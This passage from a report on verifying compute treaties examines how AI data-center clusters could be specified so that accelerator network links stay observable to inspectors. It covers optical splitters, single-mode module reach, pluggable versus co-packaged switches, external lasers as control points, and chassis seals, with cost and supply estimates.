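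## How could a cluster be specified or built so that its links stay observable?

Taps between accelerators are the hardest kind to add to a finished cluster, and much of the difficulty comes from the fiber, module reach, patch panels and switches the operator chose when ordering the cluster. Operators choose these mostly for price and power. A slightly different order could let an ordinary splitter tap a link that would otherwise need an optical amplifier.

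The table lists the main options. nacicankaya expects custom copper taps to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. The other times are guesses based on whether the parts are already on sale.

| Option | Who has to agree | Time needed | What stays unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode modules with spare reach | Operator | None beyond the normal order | Copper inside racks |
| Splitters in the patch panels | Operator and verifier | Part of construction | Copper, and cables that bypass the panels |
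| Pluggable switches where the taps go | Operator | None beyond the normal order | Copper inside racks |
| Removable optical engines with a monitoring output | Engine maker, switch vendor and operator | Probably years | Links without such engines |
| Monitoring output in a switch chip or retimer | Chip or retimer maker, and operator | At least a year | Traffic the chip leaves out of its sample |
| Control of the external lasers | Operator and verifier | Weeks | The content of all traffic |
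| Chassis seals and inspection | Operator and verifier | Weeks | Everything the chips do |

### Buying links with light to spare

Single-mode modules that suit taps would cost 0.1% of a data center's price if chosen at purchase and 1% as a full retrofit, nacicankaya estimates. For the $9.3 billion data center in the earlier examples, that is about $9 million or $93 million. Both figures are low because only one stretch of each path has to suit a tap.

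A retrofit presumably costs ten times as much as choosing the modules at purchase, because the operator pays the full price of new modules and discards working ones instead of paying only the difference in price. A unit of 256 GPUs would need 512 new 400 Gb/s modules. Bought as 256 twin modules at $585 each, they would cost about $150,000, or 1.2% of the unit's $12 million price.

Neither estimate includes labor or lost work. nacicankaya estimates that such a unit could earn $100,000 a day by serving a model, so one day of downtime would cost two-thirds as much as the modules. Swapping modules during planned maintenance would avoid most of that loss but take longer.

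Single-mode links at 200 Gb/s per lane might stay observable if they use modules with a longer reach, which can tolerate a more even splitter. At that speed, the faint side of a 90/10 splitter gives the capture device too little light. A module rated for 10 kilometers has to tolerate 4 dB of fiber loss, at the usual 0.4 dB per kilometer. On a 100-meter link almost all of that is spare, and a 50/50 splitter takes only about 3.3 dB. If the module launched 0 dBm per lane, the capture device would get -3.3 dBm, which is enough for the receivers that TeraHop tested. A two-kilometer module has only about 0.8 dB of spare fiber loss, which just covers a 90/10 splitter, so the copy would still be too faint.

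This calculation is based on rated distances, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. Longer-reach modules also cost more, and the 0.1% estimate does not include them. An operator could limit the expense by buying them only for the links that the verifier taps.

On a co-packaged switch the buyer can't choose the module. According to an Optics & Photonics News article on the rival XPO format, co-packaged and near-packaged optics tend to fix the optical configuration earlier than pluggable modules do. The buyer would therefore have to negotiate a guaranteed launch power and a permitted cable loss with the switch vendor before ordering. NVIDIA and Broadcom have published neither figure.

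### Fitting splitters while the hall is empty

Corning sells splitter cassettes in the same product lines as its ordinary data center cabling, so an operator can order panels with taps along with the cabling. It recommends a 50/50 split for most Ethernet links, and 70/30 or 80/20 where the live link needs more light. That advice dates from 2024 and may not suit faster lanes.

During construction, no training run depends on the links, so technicians can measure each one with its splitter in place and clean or replace bad connectors. In a running cluster, they would have to interrupt every link to add splitters, and would find the weakest ones when they failed.

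Parallel fibers increase the number of splitters needed to tap a cluster. A cluster of 10,368 GPUs built with Q3450 switches has 10,368 server cables with eight fibers each, so tapping every fiber takes 82,944 splitters. Modules that combine their lanes in one fiber per direction would need only 20,736. The supply of splitters is unlikely to be a problem in either case. nacicankaya cites about 200 million splitters for China Mobile alone from 2025 to 2027, twice what the accelerator links of a worldwide treaty would need. Telephone companies use different splitters from data centers, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

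If the operator installs the splitters before an agreement exists, the verifier has no reason to trust them. The panel should therefore accept replacement cassettes, so that inspectors can test samples and the verifier can install its own. Unused monitor sockets would need locked covers, because anyone who reached the panel could otherwise plug in a device and record the operator's traffic.

A splitter in a panel copies only the traffic that passes through the panel. Cankaya's design has cameras or guards watch the taps' cabling continuously, and they would also have to notice a new cable that bypasses the panel.

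### Keeping pluggable modules where the taps go

Today's main co-packaged switches use the same kind of optics on every port, so an operator who wants some pluggable links has to choose which switches to buy in pluggable form. In a three-layer network, the bottom layer has two of the five switch ports per GPU. If the switches in that layer were pluggable, every server cable would have a pluggable module at both ends, and the other 60% of the ports could still be co-packaged.

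All scale-out traffic crosses the server cables, but nacicankaya expects the links between the first two layers of switches to be the lowest practical level for taps in most clusters. Links below that level often run over copper or have little light to spare. An operator can mostly solve this by ordering single-mode modules with enough reach for the servers, but copper links inside a rack still can't be tapped this way.

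Using pluggable switches in the bottom layer would add little to the cluster's total power and cost. Co-packaged optics save about 2% of a three-layer cluster's power and 3% of its cost, so if the savings are proportional to the number of ports, the operator would give up 0.8% and 1.2%. The cost penalty could be even smaller, because generic modules for the same bandwidth as a Q3450 would cost about $72,000, while Patel and colleagues estimate that the switch's optical parts cost the buyer $80,000 to $90,000. That price includes a 60% gross margin for the vendor, on parts that cost $35,000 to $40,000. They also assume that the frontend network keeps its conventional modules, so taps at the data center boundary would hardly be affected.

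Switches that take pluggable optics should remain available for some time. *XPO*, a white paper from the switch maker Arista, describes a liquid-cooled pluggable module format that the company introduced, which carries 12.8 Tb/s per module. The format supports optics for both short multimode and long-distance links, so a buyer could choose optics with more reach than a link needs. In *Why Arista's New Optical Transceiver Is a Big Deal* (2026), Jander reports that production is not expected until 2027. Co-packaged optics may reach volume production later than that, according to DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026).

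NVIDIA is also backing both approaches. In October, Cisco (2026) announced that it and NVIDIA plan a new pluggable format, USFP, with up to 12.8 Tb/s per module and electrical lanes of 400 Gb/s. If the optical lanes also run at 400 Gb/s, the capture device will need even more light than it does now. Keeping the pluggable socket preserves the buyer's choice of optics but doesn't guarantee that a splitter will work.

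### Removable engines and built-in copies

Standards for co-packaged optics could restore some of the choice buyers lose when the module cage is removed. The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF) published a framework for co-packaging in early 2022. OIF's *Enabling Next Generation Co-Packaging Solutions* (2023) lists the projects that followed, including an external laser and a co-packaged module. OIF called the 3.2 Tb/s module specification the industry's first co-packaging standard.

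Open CPX, the newest effort, defines an optical engine that plugs into a socket near the switch chip. The group formed in March 2026 and released its specification in September (Open CPX MSA, 2026). *How open ecosystems advance CPO adoption*, by Bolig of Ciena, describes an engine with 32 lanes of 200 Gb/s in each direction. Ciena, TeraHop and Coherent each showed one in 2026. Bolig reports a concern in the industry that the first co-packaged switches are "walled gardens" that leave buyers with one supplier.

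This paragraph and the next are inference. If the socket accepts any maker's engine, a buyer who wants taps could order engines with stronger transmitters. An engine maker could also build a small splitter into the optical chip and send the copy out on separate fibers. The usual twelve-position connector has four unused positions, enough for a copy of a port's four outgoing lanes. The verifier could test the built-in copy by putting an ordinary splitter on a few randomly chosen links.

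Such a splitter would have no firmware, but it would be harder to trust than fused glass because it would sit on a chip beside electronics that inspectors can't easily check. Someone would also have to ask for it, since the group's planned scope, as quoted by Marvell, covers connectors, cooling, dimensions and the electrical, optical and management interfaces but does not mention a monitoring output.

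Bolig expects a later version of the socket to support copper connections too, so that one circuit board can take either optics or copper. A buyer could then order optics for links inside a rack that would otherwise be copper, and a splitter could copy their traffic. This would cost more and would not help with NVIDIA's soldered Ethernet engines or its copper NVLink racks.

A standard socket also does not guarantee a readable signal. SEMI's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) at Scale* (2026), an interview with Vikas Gupta of the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, explains that Open CPX defines the mechanical form of the optical engine, while the Optical Compute Interconnect group defines the optical signal. A verifier would want the purchase contract to require both specifications.

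Near-packaged engines may reach buyers sooner. James (2026) reports in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* that analysts expect them to sell in volume until the end of the decade. ServerNews' *CPO в OCP* (2026) reports that 19 companies, including Dell and Qualcomm, have joined an Open Compute Project effort on open silicon photonics for AI systems. The Open Compute Project publishes shared hardware designs.

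A monitoring output in the switch chip itself would reach more traffic, including traffic on copper links, but the chip's designer would have to add it. nacicankaya sees another advantage in replacing switches outright, because new hardware could physically separate storage, management and accelerator traffic, and inspectors could then tell from the wiring which kind a cable carries. For the near term, nacicankaya still prefers adding devices to existing links, which disrupts the operator less.

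### The external laser as a control point

A co-packaged port cannot transmit without light from its external laser module, so removing one of a Q3450's 18 modules would stop eight ports from sending. A cluster of 216 such switches would have 3,888 laser modules for inspectors to count. The use of lasers as a control point is our inference from the design of the switches, not an idea taken from a published proposal.

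If an agreement capped the bandwidth between groups of accelerators, inspectors could enforce the cap by removing some of the lasers and sealing the empty slots. The control would be coarse, because the smallest step on a Q3450 is 6.4 Tb/s.

A prover could power the disabled ports with any suitable laser, either by fitting a spare module or by feeding in light from elsewhere. Standardization makes spares easier to get, and Converge Digest reports that the OIF started a project for a pluggable external laser that connects as it slides into its slot. Counting lasers is therefore not enough without seals on the slots. Where the fibers have splitters, the verifier could also check with a power meter that the disabled ports stay dark.

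A port without a laser can still receive, because its photodiode needs no light source. Ordinary network links need both directions, so the link would normally fail, but a prover who could rewrite the switch's software might still use the port for one-way traffic. Cankaya proposes using receivers without lasers to guarantee that a link into the verification cluster carries data only one way. To block a link completely, inspectors would have to disable the transmitters at both ends. The pluggable modules in servers contain their own lasers, so a prover could also connect servers directly to each other and bypass the switches.

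Stronger laser modules might also make up for the light lost in a splitter. With a 90/10 splitter, a port would need about 19% more light. If the engine could handle it, the vendor could supply the stronger modules without changing the rest of the switch.

External laser modules may not last as a control point. Gupta told SEMI that the industry wants to move lasers closer to the silicon or onto it, and inspectors could not remove or count lasers built into the package without opening the switch. NVIDIA is not alone in using external modules, though. Lightmatter (2026), a maker of optical chips, announced its own in October 2026 alongside its co-packaged optics.

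### Sealing and inspecting the chassis

A seal on a co-packaged switch would show whether someone had opened it, for example to reroute the internal fibers or add an exit that bypasses the front panel. Cankaya treats seals as one of several layers of protection and doubts that anyone will soon be able to prove that a capable state has not tampered with unguarded hardware. His design adds cameras, sensors or vetted guards, has inspectors check any seals at random, and records who enters the building and which devices they touch. He does not discuss switch chassis, so the rest of this subsection is inference.

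Repairs are the main practical problem. At the failure rate from Meta's test of Broadcom's switches, a 128-port switch would have a failure about every 2.3 years, and 200 switches would have about 86 a year. That rate probably rests on only a handful of failures. Technicians can replace a laser module from outside, but other repairs would break the seal. The parties could agree that an operator will either leave a dead port alone until an inspector arrives or replace the whole switch with a sealed spare.

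An inspection at installation would be more useful than the seal. Inspectors could open a random sample of switches, compare the internal fibers with the vendor's drawings, and then seal the switches. The vendor would have to share those drawings, and the operator would have to let inspectors handle expensive liquid-cooled equipment. Unused front-panel ports would need sealed caps, since a short cable between two of them could carry traffic that bypasses every splitter.

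A sealed switch can still run changed software or drop packets from a mirrored copy.

### Retrofit or specification

Cankaya's working paper sets a target for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to deploy. A full retrofit to single-mode modules would cost about 1%, but would be slow on a world scale. By nacicankaya's figures, a treaty covering 100 million H100 equivalents would require 200 million new 400 Gb/s modules for the accelerator links if every unit needed conversion, equal in capacity to 100 million 800 Gb/s modules. The note cites a projection for 2026 of 49 million modules at 800 Gb/s and 22 million at 1.6 Tb/s, equivalent to 93 million at 800 Gb/s. At that rate, the retrofit would use about 13 months of world output, and manufacturers already struggle to meet demand.

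The real number would be lower because many links already use single-mode fiber, but the estimate still shows why specification matters while the industry is growing this fast. By nacicankaya's figures, about 85% of the capacity expected by 2027 had not yet been installed in April 2026, and a purchase requirement could have covered most of it at a tenth of the retrofit cost.

Retrofits will still be necessary. Bolig cites a forecast by the market researcher LightCounting that co-packaged optics will overtake pluggables around 2031 among ports of 200 Gb/s and faster. Assuming operators keep a switch for five years, which is not a published replacement cycle, a pluggable switch bought in 2030 would run until 2035. A treaty would have to cover both kinds of switch for most of that time. Pluggable switches will be easier to adapt, because inspectors can swap a weak module for one that emits more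 light. On links between co-packaged switches, the verifier will have to work with whatever the vendor built.

The most urgent design choices are therefore the ones that vendors and standards groups are settling now, including those for the first XPO products and the Open CPX engines. If nobody asks for spare optical power or a monitoring output before these ship, a verifier may have to wait for the next generation of products.

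While no treaty exists, operators have little reason to ask for taps on a verifier's behalf. Some already buy splitters to monitor network performance, the vendor Corning's stated use for them, and might accept a 0.1% premium for that purpose alone. Others will see taps only as an extra source of lost light and failed links. A government that funds or buys a cluster could require taps in the contract, and would need only the operator's agreement for all but the co-packaged links.
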